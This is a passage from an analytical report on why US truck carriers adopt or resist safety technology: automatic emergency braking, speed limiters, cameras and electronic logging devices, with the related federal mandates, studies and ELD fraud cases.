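Suppliers said that some small carriers accepted that AEB worked but thought they had too few trucks to need it. This is a mistake, because a fleet of ten trucks has fewer crashes than a fleet of a thousand, but each truck is about as likely to crash. The small carriers in the survey described earlier, who ranked cost first, may have reasoned the same way.

Insurers offered little help, generally lowering a fleet's premium only after its claims fell, which could take several years. They had some reason for caution, since published estimates of AEB's effectiveness ranged from 16% to 52% and results depended on how a fleet trained its drivers and maintained its brakes. However, ATG Risk Solutions, which supplies insurers with vehicle data, had a score that gave fleets credit for AEB. Carriers also worried that AEB could hurt them in lawsuits, because the system records each time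 it intervenes and a plaintiff could use those records to argue that a company had ignored warnings about a dangerous driver.

AEB added almost nothing to a truck's resale value, which made it a worse purchase for carriers that sold their trucks early. But second owners got it nearly free, so the researchers thought the used market might be a good place to promote AEB to small carriers, though some second owners may have switched it off.

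Drivers disliked the false alarms. In a field study for NHTSA, 150 trucks with AEB drove about 2.5 million miles without a rear-end crash. The system braked 264 times, several of them by mistake, though mostly briefly. The warnings were a bigger nuisance. Drivers got dozens of minor alerts an hour, and most alerts about stationary objects came from things like bridges and road signs. Fleets in the ATA group called driver acceptance the biggest barrier, ahead of cost. A large carrier can replace a driver who quits over the alerts more easily than a small one can.

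The complaints about braking had some basis beyond prejudice against early versions. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes the investigation into Daimler trucks mentioned above, which the agency upgraded in October 2025. The agency had 347 reports of trucks that may have braked for no reason, including 24 that involved a crash and one that involved a death. That is about one report for every 720 of an estimated 250,000 trucks, but many drivers probably never filed one. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. Daimler's own systems all failed at similar rates, while a Wabco system on the same models drew significantly fewer claims.

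By the time of the Virginia Tech study, truck manufacturers had begun to make AEB standard on many models, but they also offered deletion credits, which are price reductions for buyers who had the device removed. A buyer offered a $2,000 credit, for example, effectively pays $2,000 to keep AEB, as if it were an optional extra. Manufacturers kept the credit amounts private, and a fleet with more bargaining power might get a larger one.

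A deletion credit differs from an optional extra in that the buyer has to ask for a safety device to be taken off, and a jury may hear about that request after a crash. The researchers' first recommendation was for FMCSA to work with the industry to warn fleets of this risk. They guessed that this could raise adoption by 5% to 10% for less than $100,000, though nobody had yet established how much liability a deletion would create.

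### Promotion without a requirement

FMCSA had asked the researchers how to reach a take rate of 90% without a mandate. They proposed ten actions and identified four as cheap and quick: the warnings about deletion, calculators for fleets, standards for training and data use, and more consistent controls and alerts. They conceded that even these might not achieve 90% in the near future, and they saw no feasible way to reach it for medium-duty trucks. Suppliers sold AEB only on trucks with stability control, which the law did not require on medium-duty trucks, so buyers often had to pay for both. The stability control mandate had already removed this obstacle for heavy tractors.

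In September 2019, FMCSA launched Tech-Celerate Now, a campaign to promote AEB and other driver-assistance devices. The campaign placed articles in the trade press, sent speakers and exhibits to industry events, and opened a website in April 2021. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Survey Study of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024) summarises surveys taken in 2020, before the outreach, and in autumn 2021.

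| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses from carrier executives | 200 | 145 |
| Responses from drivers | 726 | 646 |
| Awareness of the devices, executives | 80% | 79% |
| Awareness of the devices, drivers | 52% | 60% |
| Average adoption score, executives | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Average adoption score, drivers | 12.8 | 18.8 |

The adoption score averages what respondents reported about all the devices, so it does not measure uptake of AEB alone. The score rose in both groups, but the campaign may not have caused the rise, because adoption was already growing and there was no comparison group outside the campaign's reach. Among people who had heard of the campaign, 13% of executives and 4% of drivers said it had swayed a purchase towards the devices.

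Executives decide what to buy, and most of them already knew about the devices before the campaign. They were no more aware of them afterwards. Both groups named money as the biggest influence on adoption, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emphasize ADAS's Positive Impact on Enhancing Driver Control to Counter Negative Perceptions* (2024). An advertising campaign could do little to change the finances. The largest increase among executives was in road-facing cameras, which can also help a carrier defend itself in court.

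Voluntary adoption went much further in cars. Twenty carmakers promised to make AEB standard under an agreement arranged by NHTSA and IIHS, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they now fit it to nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Because the promise bound the manufacturers, car buyers had little chance to save money by going without AEB. The Virginia Tech researchers had doubted that truck makers would make a similar promise. With so few truck makers, any that held out would feel less pressure to join and could win orders from fleets that did not want AEB.

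### The unfinished mandate

The European Union, by contrast, passed a requirement in 2009, and all new commercial vehicles sold there since November 2015 have needed AEB. The estimated US take rate in 2015 was 30%.

In the United States, four safety groups petitioned NHTSA to require AEB on heavy trucks, and the agency agreed in 2015 to begin work on a rule. In November 2021, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the Department of Transportation two years to require AEB on every commercial vehicle that already had to have ESC. NHTSA and FMCSA announced a proposed rule in June 2023 and published it in July.

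The proposed standard would require the truck to warn the driver and brake automatically at any speed above 10 km/h (6.2 mph). On a test track, the truck would have to avoid hitting a vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. In two false-alarm tests, it would have to avoid braking hard for a steel plate on the road or when passing between two parked cars. It would also have to alert the driver when the system failed, even if the cause was only snow on the sensor. Carriers would have to maintain AEB and keep it switched on.

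The proposal went further than Congress had required by covering most trucks over 10,000 pounds, which would need ESC as well as AEB. The agencies expected this to prevent 19,118 crashes, 155 deaths and 8,814 injuries a year once every covered vehicle had both systems. Heavy tractors would have to comply about three years after the final rule and lighter trucks about four, and small manufacturers would get an extra year. Existing trucks would be exempt, according to Land Line's *FMCSA, NHTSA announce proposal to require AEBs on heavy vehicles*.

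ATA supported the proposed rule. Its vice-president for safety policy, Dan Horvath, called it "timely and appropriate" in Truckinginfo's *Proposed rule would require automatic emergency braking stability control*. The association had already urged manufacturers in 2015 to make AEB standard. Its larger members may have had the same competitive motive as with stability control.

OOIDA had objected in 2020 that sudden braking for no reason could cause a crash behind the truck, and said Congress should listen to drivers before promoting systems that take control away from them. The Daimler investigation strengthens that argument. It also supports the proposed false-alarm tests, although two track tests cannot cover everything on the road that could cause a radar to give a false alarm.

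The agencies missed the 2023 deadline and still have no final rule. They had scheduled one, but FreightWaves' *FMCSA pumps the brakes on new trucking regulations* reports that they decided to issue a second proposal instead. Trucksafe, a trucking-compliance firm, says the second proposal was due in July 2026 and would seek comments on revised equipment standards and maintenance duties. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

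The separate AEB rule for cars, which NHTSA finished in 2024, also faces delay. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031 because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). If the truck rule were finished in early 2027 and kept the 2023 timetable, it would first apply to heavy tractors built from September 2030, 23 years after Meritor Wabco began selling the device.

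## Speed limiters and video cameras

Automatic emergency braking pays for itself only if the truck would otherwise have crashed. But a speed limiter saves fuel whenever the driver would otherwise have gone faster, and a video camera can help the carrier win a legal dispute after a crash. If low-margin carriers will buy safety equipment that has other benefits, both devices should be common, even in small fleets.

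### The fuel saving

A speed limiter is a setting in the engine's computer that stops the engine from pushing the truck beyond a maximum speed the owner has chosen, though the truck can still roll faster downhill. The computer calculates the truck's speed from the rotation of the drive shaft, the axle ratio and the tyre size. *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012) reports that nearly all heavy truck engines since the mid-1990s have had the feature, so turning it on costs almost nothing. The equipment for changing the setting costs $500 to $1,000, but large buyers often get it with their trucks, and an owner with one truck can pay a dealer to make the change.

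A truck that drove half of its 85,991 miles in 2025 at 65 mph instead of 70 would have saved about $1,400 in fuel, nearly twice the roughly $760 that the average truckload carrier earned per truck that year. This estimate rests on a rough assumption that a truck at those speeds burns about half its fuel overcoming air resistance. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so it is 14% lower at 65 mph than at 70, and the truck would need 7% less fuel per mile. Fuel cost carriers 48.2 cents a mile in 2025, based on the difference between ATRI's cost figures with and without fuel.

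The same miles take about 47 hours longer, so the fuel saving is around $30 for each extra hour on the road. Carriers often pay drivers by the mile, as all 20 carriers in Hanowski and colleagues' crash study did. A carrier that does so keeps the saving, while the driver works the extra hours unpaid. An owner-operator gets the saving but loses the time, and may reasonably value an hour at more than $30. A Canadian government study that Hanowski and colleagues summarise counted both fuel and lost productivity, and still found total costs at 65 mph 2% lower than at 70 mph and 9.5% lower than at 75 mph.

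### Who uses limiters

Limiters are much more common in large fleets than in small ones. In early results from a 2007 ATRI survey, the median carrier with limiters had 79 trucks and the median carrier without them had 10, Work Truck reported. By 2015, 85.1% of the fleets in ATRI's annual cost survey, which under-represents the smallest carriers, used limiters, according to Overdrive's *report speed limiter usage already prevalent among large fleets*. *What Safety Strategies and Technologies are Trucking Fleets Using in 2024?* (Lockridge, 2024) reports that 51% of fleets used limiters, and that fleets with more than 100 trucks were over twice as likely to use them as fleets with fewer than 25.

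Carriers value the fuel that speed limiters save. In an ATRI survey reported in CCJ's *Speed limiters, aluminum wheels most common fuel saving devices for truck fleets*, more than 84% said they used limiters to save fuel. The survey included only 96 fleets, according to Supply Chain Dive, and small fleets were the most resistant to every kind of fuel-saving device.

A speed limiter mainly helps an employer control a driver who does not pay for the fuel, which helps explain why small carriers pass up a nearly free device that saves money. Owner-operators pay for their own fuel and can save it by slowing down, so low adoption among them is poor evidence that they neglect fuel or safety. Some carriers also thought limiters were unsafe. According to FleetOwner, 40% of carriers without limiters in the 2007 survey gave safety as their main reason, and another 18.2% said their owner-operators refused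 them.

Carriers that use limiters often set them high. In Lockridge's 2024 survey, 62% of users allowed 68 mph or more and 21% allowed more than 70 mph. In ATRI's 2007 results, reported in Truck News' *ATRI study reveals preliminary findings on speed limiter use*, 34% of small and medium-sized fleets chose 70 mph or more, compared with 15% of large ones. About 30% of carriers said drivers tampering with the setting was a problem.

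### Do limiters prevent crashes?

The main American evidence is a study by Hanowski and colleagues, which FMCSA sponsored. They compared 14 carriers that used limiters with six that did not, using records of 15,866 crashes from 2007 to 2009 over 138,075 truck-years (one truck in service for one year). Reviewers who did not know which carriers had limiters picked out the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe, about 15% of the total. These included crashes in which a truck hit the vehicle ahead on a road with a speed limit of at least 60 mph.

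| Crashes per 100 trucks a year | With limiters | Without limiters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limiter-relevant, all trucks pooled | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Limiter-relevant, average across carriers and years | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes, all trucks pooled | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| All crashes, average across carriers and years | 11.2 | 9.1 |

The researchers preferred the averages because the largest fleets dominate the pooled figures. In their statistical model, the relevant crash rate was 1.94 times as high without limiters as with them (95% confidence interval: 1.07 to 3.49). If the limiters caused that difference, they reduced the rate by about half, though the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 7% to 71%.

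Carriers that use limiters may be more careful in general. The researchers replied that careful carriers would have fewer crashes of every kind, but the difference in average overall crash rates was not statistically significant. This reply is weak because the overall rates are hard to compare, since some carriers reported every scraped mirror and others reported only major crashes.

The two groups also did different work. Eleven of the 14 carriers with limiters were less-than-truckload firms, while five of the six without them mixed several kinds of freight and used owner-operators. All six carriers without limiters averaged trips of 500 miles or more, as did six of the 14 with limiters. Trucks on long trips probably cover more highway miles. Because the study counted crashes per truck, not per mile, the carriers without limiters would probably have had more highway crashes anyway. Their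 drivers also had worse federal safety scores. Among the carriers with limiters, those that chose lower speeds did not have fewer relevant crashes. Limiters probably prevent some crashes, but a reduction of half looks too high.

### The Canadian mandates and the speed-difference argument

Ontario and Quebec made limiters compulsory in January 2009, with a maximum of 105 km/h (65 mph). The rule also applied to trucks from outside the two provinces. For the first six months, the authorities mostly checked settings rather than issuing fines.

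Before the mandates, Transport Canada, the federal transport department, simulated their effects. On a simulated Toronto motorway, limiters set at 105 km/h improved its safety measure by 16% on average, with gains in 21 of 30 runs. Safety got worse in some simulations with heavy traffic and many vehicles joining or leaving the road, because drivers had less room to change speed or lane.

Crash records from after mandates have not settled the matter. In Britain, the crash involvement rate of speed-limited trucks fell by 26% between 1993, when limiters became compulsory, and 2005. Officials believed that limiters played a significant part but could not separate their effect from other causes. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), the US regulators FMCSA and NHTSA raised the same objection to foreign evaluations and added that American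 traffic, trucks and drivers might respond differently.

OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, argues that limiters cause crashes by making trucks slower than the cars around them. More cars then have to pass, and more may run into the back of a truck or collide with one near a ramp. Two limited trucks can also block a road while one passes the other. A truck going 66 mph that has to gain 250 feet on one going 65 needs nearly three minutes and more than three miles to do it. Britain and Sweden restricted overtaking by trucks on some roads after limiters caused problems of this kind.

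However, higher speed itself does harm. It gives drivers less time to react, and crash energy rises with the square of speed. A review for Transport Canada found good evidence that driving faster than the surrounding traffic is dangerous, but no firm evidence that driving somewhat slower is. Limiters also reduce speed differences between trucks and stop trucks from overtaking cars that are keeping to the limit. Cars already tend to go faster than trucks. When ATRI measured speeds in a 75 mph zone, 92% of trucks obeyed the limit but only 45% of cars did.

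OOIDA's better argument is that limiters would not prevent most speeding crashes. In an ATRI analysis of federal crash data, speeding played a part in 27.8% of truck crashes, but only 2.8% were linked to exceeding the posted limit. The data often did not show whether a speeding truck had exceeded the limit. The other speeding crashes include some where the truck was within the limit but going too fast for a bend, rain or traffic. A limiter set at 65 mph would not stop a truck from taking a 30 mph bend at 45.

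### The withdrawn US mandate

In 2006, ATA, the safety group Road Safe America and others petitioned for a US mandate that would limit trucks over 26,000 pounds to 68 mph. An earlier federal report had called the benefits of a mandate "questionable" and estimated that limiters might prevent about 30 deaths a year, FleetOwner reported. When the 2012 study came out, ATA's president said it strengthened the case, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA study*.

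As with stability control, large carriers had little to lose from a mandate, which would also have taken away an advantage of their smaller rivals. A small carrier could offer customers faster delivery than a large one, and could offer drivers a truck without a limiter. More than 80% of drivers in OOIDA's 2007 survey said they would rather work for a carrier that did not require a limiter, though 77% of carriers in another survey said that limiters made no difference to hiring or retention. The issue still mattered much more to drivers than to carriers in 2024, when drivers ranked speed limiters fifth among the industry's problems and carriers left them out of their top ten (Murray 2025).

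In September 2016, NHTSA and FMCSA proposed requiring speed limiters on new heavy vehicles and making interstate carriers keep them working. They asked for comments on maximum speeds of 60, 65 and 68 mph, and estimated that the rule would cost $209 million to $1.56 billion a year, depending on the speed. At 65 mph, they expected it to save 63 to 214 lives and $848 million in fuel and emissions a year. For safety, they counted only the benefit of less severe crashes, because they could not estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent or cause.

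The fuel saving is a questionable benefit to claim for a mandate, because carriers could already save fuel by slowing down. Those that had not slowed down may have valued their time more than the fuel. The agencies themselves thought the rule could reduce the profits of some small owner-operators.

FMCSA tried again in 2022 with a plan to make carriers turn on the limiters already in their trucks. Of the 15,638 comments it received, more than 15,000 opposed the plan and about 300 gave it some support. United Parcel Service was among the opponents worried about speed differences, so the opposition was not confined to small firms.

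In July 2025 FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew both proposals. They said they still could not tell whether limiters would reduce crashes overall, and that a national maximum would undercut states that allow trucks to drive faster than 68 mph. They also argued that voluntary adoption of devices such as automatic emergency braking showed that "markets are progressing" towards similar goals. Voluntary adoption of these devices is a weak substitute for requiring limiters, because fewer than half of new heavy trucks had emergency braking in 2020, by the agencies' own figure, and it works less well at highway speeds.

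### Cameras that clear the carrier

A road-facing camera can benefit a carrier when somebody else causes a crash. Transport Topics' *Trucking Fleets Adopt ADAS to Improve Highway Safety* gives an example from Pitt Ohio, a large carrier that began fitting cameras in 2011. Two weeks later, a car driver caused a crash that did $34,000 of damage to the company's equipment. Police watched the footage and cited the driver. Pitt Ohio recovered the $34,000 and nobody sued it.

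Carriers expect footage to help them more often than it hurts. One safety executive in the article, citing ATRI, said the car driver is at fault in about 80% of crashes between a car and a large truck. Another carrier's chairman said when a plaintiff's lawyer calls, he offers to show the video and may never hear from the lawyer again.

In the adoption condition from the first section, Pitt Ohio's $34,000 is part of the side benefit *b*. But it is not a gain to society, because the other side paid it and the equipment was still damaged. Society gains only from fairer settlements, lower legal costs and any effect the footage has on how people drive. A carrier can therefore have a strong reason to buy a camera that prevents no crashes.

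Cameras have spread quickly. Lockridge (2026), in *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?*, reports an ATRI insurance survey in which average deployment of road-facing cameras rose from 70% in 2021 to 87% in 2024, the highest of any device. The 2024 trade-magazine survey, which had more small fleets, found only 39% of fleets using them. But the gap by size was modest, with 30% of fleets with fewer than 100 trucks using them and 40% of larger ones. The gap was wider for automatic emergency braking, at 9% of fleets with fewer than 25 trucks and 43% of those with 100 or more.

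ATRI also checked which devices were associated with lower liability losses per mile. It found six, including automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning, which had the strongest link. Neither road-facing nor driver-facing cameras were among them. This does not prove that cameras fail to reduce losses, because when almost every fleet has a device, few without it are left for comparison. Carriers that buy the other six devices may also be safer for other reasons, so the link does not prove that those devices work. Most of the evidence in favour of cameras is anecdotal, and some comes from sellers. For example, in Fleet Maintenance's *Nuclear verdict disarmament*, the head of a camera company describes a customer whose footage cleared it in three incidents in a row, which is evidence of a legal benefit but not of fewer crashes.

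Insurers have not reliably rewarded carriers for buying safety technology. An earlier ATRI study, covered by Heavy Duty Trucking, found no significant link between newly adopted safety technology and premiums, although cameras were the most commonly adopted device. A consultant quoted by Transport Topics said some insurers offer discounts or smaller increases to fleets that can show better results. As with emergency braking, the carrier usually has to improve its record before it gets a better rate. ATRI (2026) found that fleets that paid more of their own claims had lower combined losses and premiums, regardless of size.

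### Drivers' objections and unused recordings

Many systems also have a camera that films the driver. It can detect a phone in the driver's hand or signs of distraction, and some versions warn the driver immediately. This camera is probably the more useful one for preventing crashes, but its use grew the least of the devices in ATRI's survey. Average deployment rose by 8 percentage points between 2021 and 2024, and 5% of fleets reduced their use of it.

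Drivers dislike being watched at work, and long-haul drivers also live in their cabs. One carrier responds to their worries by playing footage at safety meetings that has protected the company, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *trucking company fights back against nuclear verdicts*. That may persuade drivers to accept a road-facing camera, but it is a weaker argument for a driver-facing one.

Recordings also create the legal risk that carriers feared from emergency braking. If a system flags a driver for following too closely 30 times in two months, nobody at the carrier looks at the alerts, and the driver then hits a car from behind, the carrier can no longer say it did not know. The chairman of Cargo Transporters, one of the carriers in the Transport Topics article, said that a fleet using such systems has to be committed to acting on what they reveal.

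That commitment costs money, because someone has to review the alerts, coach drivers and keep records of both. A large fleet can employ a safety manager for this, but in a ten-truck fleet the job may fall to an owner who also drives. A carrier can limit the risk by buying only a road-facing camera and saving only the footage of crashes. It then keeps most of the legal benefit but loses most of the chance to correct bad driving.

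### Monitoring bought for productivity

Carriers were buying onboard computers to monitor their trucks in the 1980s and 1990s, long before video became cheap. Basic models recorded speed and idling, which let a carrier check how a driver treated the truck. Advanced models also showed dispatchers where the truck was and let them message the driver, so they could find the truck another load sooner. Thomas Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) estimates that by 1997 the advanced models had raised capacity utilisation, roughly the amount of paid hauling a truck does, by 13% on the trucks that had them. This gain did not depend on preventing crashes.

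A 2006 survey of 415 large carriers, summarised by Hanowski and colleagues, covered 26 safety-related technologies and again found the biggest firms furthest ahead in adopting them. A dispatcher with hundreds of trucks has more to gain from tracking them than an owner-operator, who already knows where the truck is.

Side benefits can therefore lead carriers with thin margins to buy safety equipment without a mandate, but carriers will favour the equipment that is most useful to them. A carrier would turn on a limiter that costs almost nothing and saves $1,400 a year even if it had no effect on crashes, so wide use of limiters is weak evidence of how many lives they save. Side benefits also affect how carriers use the equipment. A carrier that wants to save fuel without losing drivers may set its limiters at 70 mph when 65 would be safer. One that bought cameras to defend itself in court only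 needs to store the footage, and may not coach its drivers, because coaching costs extra and much of the benefit goes to other people on the road.

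## Electronic logging devices

An electronic logging device (ELD) records how long a driver has been at the wheel. Speed limiters and cameras can earn a carrier money even if they prevent no crashes, but an ELD can lose money for a carrier whose drivers sometimes work longer than the law allows, which has to pay for the device and then gives up the extra miles. The side benefit *b* in the adoption condition is negative for such a carrier. Many small carriers therefore did not install ELDs until December 2017, when FMCSA began to require them at nearly every carrier.

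### Driving hours and paper logs

Federal law has limited truckers' hours since the 1930s to keep exhausted drivers off the road. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes the current limits. A driver may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off. Drivers also may not work more than 70 hours in eight days. Time spent waiting at a warehouse counts toward the 14 hours.

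For most of that time, drivers recorded their hours by hand. A driver who had driven for 13 hours could write down 11, and a roadside inspector had little to check it against. The logbooks were so unreliable that people often called them "comic books" (Lockridge 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). Levinson's *‘Data Driven’ Review* notes that employers and customers also got around the limits when there was money to be made.

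An ELD is connected to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving, so the driver cannot simply write down a shorter trip. The driver still has to enter what happens while the truck is parked, so the device checks driving time better than rest. For example, a driver who is helping to unload can claim to be off duty.

IIHS first petitioned to replace paper logs more than 29 years before the rule requiring electronic ones, according to its article *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). Congress ordered the change in 2012. In 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that it would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

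Most large carriers adopted electronic recorders before the rule required them, but small carriers fought the mandate hard. *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices* (Hickman, Guo and colleagues) notes that suppliers first marketed the recorders as productivity tools, and large carriers had used onboard computers for that purpose since the 1980s. Large carriers also broke the hours rules less often, so they had little to lose from accurate records.

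### Fewer hours violations, but no fewer crashes

The main evaluation is Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021). *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* compares the change in crashes at small carriers with the change at eight large carriers that had installed ELDs years earlier and so were little affected by the rule. A simple comparison of 2017 with 2018 could mislead, because crashes also rise and fall with the economy and the weather. If ELDs prevented crashes, crashes at small carriers should have fallen relative to those at the large ones.

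According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, the study covered about four million roadside inspections and every crash in federal records from January 1, 2017 to September 1, 2018. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate. The researchers' article in MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, reports that 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators before the mandate found an intentional violation, such as a false log. The share fell to 8.0% in the first months, when enforcement was light, and to 6.0% after April 1, 2018, when penalties increased. It then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to how rarely inspectors stop any one driver.

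The other results were less encouraging. The table compares weekly averages from January to the start of September in each year.

| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Owner-operators | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | +11.6% | About the same rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |

Inspectors recorded an average of 248 unsafe driving violations a week by owner-operators in 2017 and 356 in 2018. These violations include speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes. The study's main estimate for single-truck carriers is a smaller increase of 26%, presumably because it allows for other changes over the period. Scott and colleagues concluded only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' and may have risen.

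The mandate therefore achieved much of the intended compliance, but the safety gains expected from it were not visible.

### Racing the clock

Most long-distance drivers earn money only when the truck is moving. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles a day by driving for 12 hours at an average of 60 mph and hiding the hour over the legal limit. With an ELD, the driver stops at 11 hours and, at the same speed, covers 660 miles and earns 8% less. To get back to 720 miles, the driver has to average more than 65 mph.

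FreightWaves followed a couple, Lisa and Lee Schmitt, who were carrying eggs from Minnesota to Iowa. They came on duty at 9 a.m., so they had to stop driving by 11 p.m., but a trailer fault and slow loading kept them at the warehouse until 2 p.m. The trip should have taken six hours, and they arrived in time. If delays had left them half an hour away at 11 p.m., they would have had to rest until 9 a.m. and would have missed their 9 a.m. appointment. They could have driven the last half hour and hidden it on a paper log, but a driver with an ELD who is running late can only make up the time by driving faster.

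Criminologists call this offence displacement, a shift from a monitored violation to an unmonitored one. The ELD mandate made it harder to hide long hours but did nothing to stop drivers from tailgating. The shift can make roads more dangerous if the new offence is worse than the old one, and unsafe driving is much more strongly linked to fatal crashes than fatigue is, according to research cited in the University of Arkansas summary.

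A 2018 federal study cited by FreightWaves gives the explanation some support. It found that an extra 15 minutes of waiting at a warehouse was associated with a 6.2% higher expected crash rate. Waiting uses up a driver's legal hours, so it creates similar pressure to hurry afterwards.

Small carriers feel this pressure more. A large carrier can keep spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver can drop one, hook up another and leave. If a small carrier cannot afford spare trailers, its driver has to wait while workers load the trailer. Large carriers are also more likely to have speed limiters, which would have stopped many of their drivers from speeding up.

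According to Heavy Duty Trucking, Scott and colleagues also offered a simpler reason why crashes did not fall. A driver who crashes after exceeding the legal hours faces serious legal trouble, so drivers who exceeded them may already have been especially careful. Stopping them from driving over the limit would then prevent few crashes. This would explain why crashes stayed level, but not why unsafe-driving violations rose.

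The researchers suggested more flexible hours as a remedy. Speed limiters are another possibility, though they would not stop drivers from tailgating. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* reports that OOIDA's research foundation welcomed the finding that ELDs had not improved safety but warned that safety advocates might use the study to argue for limiters.

### How much the study proves

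The study covers less than nine months after the mandate began, including only five months of strict enforcement. Drivers and dispatchers were still learning to plan around the devices, and customers had little time to speed up loading, so the long-run effect could be better than the early one.

The forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes a year was also too small for a study like this to test. It amounted to about 35 fewer crashes a week nationwide, while heavy vehicles rear-end other vehicles more than 1,100 times a week, so ordinary variation could easily hide it. By one federal estimate that FreightWaves cites, fatigue was a factor in truck crashes that killed an average of 85 people a year between 2005 and 2009, so even a perfect device would have had a limited effect on deaths. The study is still evidence against a large safety gain at small carriers.

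The eight large carriers are a good control group in that they already had ELDs, but they are otherwise a poor match for a one-truck business. Large fleets were buying automatic emergency braking quickly in these years, which may have held their crashes down while small carriers' crashes rose with traffic. Freight was also strong in 2018. The researchers controlled for total freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but neither measures how many miles small carriers drove. If small carriers' trucks were busier, they would have had more crashes and speeding tickets with or without ELDs.

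Another weakness of violation counts is that they depend on whom the police stop. Officers may have pulled over more of the small carriers' trucks for speeding because they wanted to check for the new device. The researchers adjusted for the number of inspections, but that would not correct for a change in why officers made them.

An analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. He thought drivers slowed down because many ELDs come with systems that report a truck's speed to the carrier. His finding conflicts with Scott and colleagues less than it seems to, because the industry-wide total can fall while violations by owner-operators rise, and owner-operators have no head office to receive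 those speed reports. His comparison also sets autumn and winter against spring and summer, whereas Scott and colleagues compared the same months of each year. He did not dispute their finding on crashes.

Hickman and colleagues had earlier found fewer crashes among trucks with electronic recorders, using carriers' own data. But those carriers had chosen to install the recorders and may have been more careful to begin with. Later national figures look worse, but they are weak evidence of the mandate's effect. FreightWaves reports that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4% from 2016 to 2020, a period that began before the mandate and ended in the pandemic. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but by then every kind of carrier had ELDs, so there is no comparison group.

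The fall in recorded hours violations is therefore well established, and the mandate probably also led drivers at small carriers to drive faster. It is still unclear whether the mandate made the roads more dangerous overall.

### The exemption for old trucks

Trucks with engines from before 2000 do not need an ELD, because many of those engines cannot supply the data it needs. Their drivers must still obey the hours limits but may keep paper logs. FMCSA confirmed the exemption in 2026, according to its *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026).

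A carrier could use the exemption to avoid monitoring by keeping or buying an old truck. The University of Arkansas summary raised this as a question for future research, and there seem to be no public data on how often it happens. Cost probably limits it, since old trucks break down more and burn more fuel. A carrier that did this would usually also lack newer safety equipment such as stability control.

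### Devices that their makers certified

From February 2016, FMCSA let ELD suppliers certify their own devices and add them to the agency's public register, as Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* explains. Critics objected to self-certification before the ELD mandate took effect.

Self-certification can be reasonable when a company has a lot to lose from certifying falsely. Truck manufacturers also certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, including the one for stability control, but a manufacturer such as Daimler has factories and a brand to protect and could face an expensive recall. An ELD supplier may have little more than some software and a website, and under the old system it could register a revoked device again.

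No carrier wants stability control that does not work, but a carrier that plans to break the hours rules wants a logging device that lets it do so. The mandate forced such carriers to buy a device, and some suppliers competed for their business by selling ones that were easy to cheat. Honest carriers could not easily tell these devices from the others because all were on the same government list.

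Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports what the agency says it found. Some suppliers let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which happens when someone shortens the recorded driving time without changing the distance (650 miles in five hours is 130 mph). Another method is to invent a second driver and assign them some of the hours.

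Drivers at a 200-truck fleet swore in court documents that their ELD came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. FMCSA revoked two other devices in May 2026, and CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that they shared an address and an owner with that ELD.

This kind of fraud also makes the fall in hours violations harder to interpret, because inspectors record only the violations they detect and a well-edited log appears compliant. Fraud on this scale may not have existed in 2018, but a low violation rate today is weaker evidence that drivers are rested than it would be if the devices were reliable.

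FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes a December 2022 crash in Virginia in which a Triton Logistics truck killed three people. The company had been falsifying logs with fake drivers to hide working hours. After investigating, the National Transportation Safety Board urged FMCSA to tighten its ELD requirements.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors, has since compared carriers that inspectors caught tampering with logging devices during a three-day campaign in May 2026 with other carriers. The carriers caught tampering had a 55.7% higher crash rate (Lockridge 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). The alliance warned that this is only an association. A carrier that fakes its logs may also neglect its brakes, and the tampering carriers did have more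 vehicles ordered off the road for violations. But the comparison group must include some carriers that tampered without getting caught, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

### Revocations and tighter vetting

FMCSA revoked 79 devices between January 2025 and May 2026, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026). On November 12, 2026, it removed 133, the most ever in a single day. It revoked 121 of them, and suppliers withdrew the other 12.

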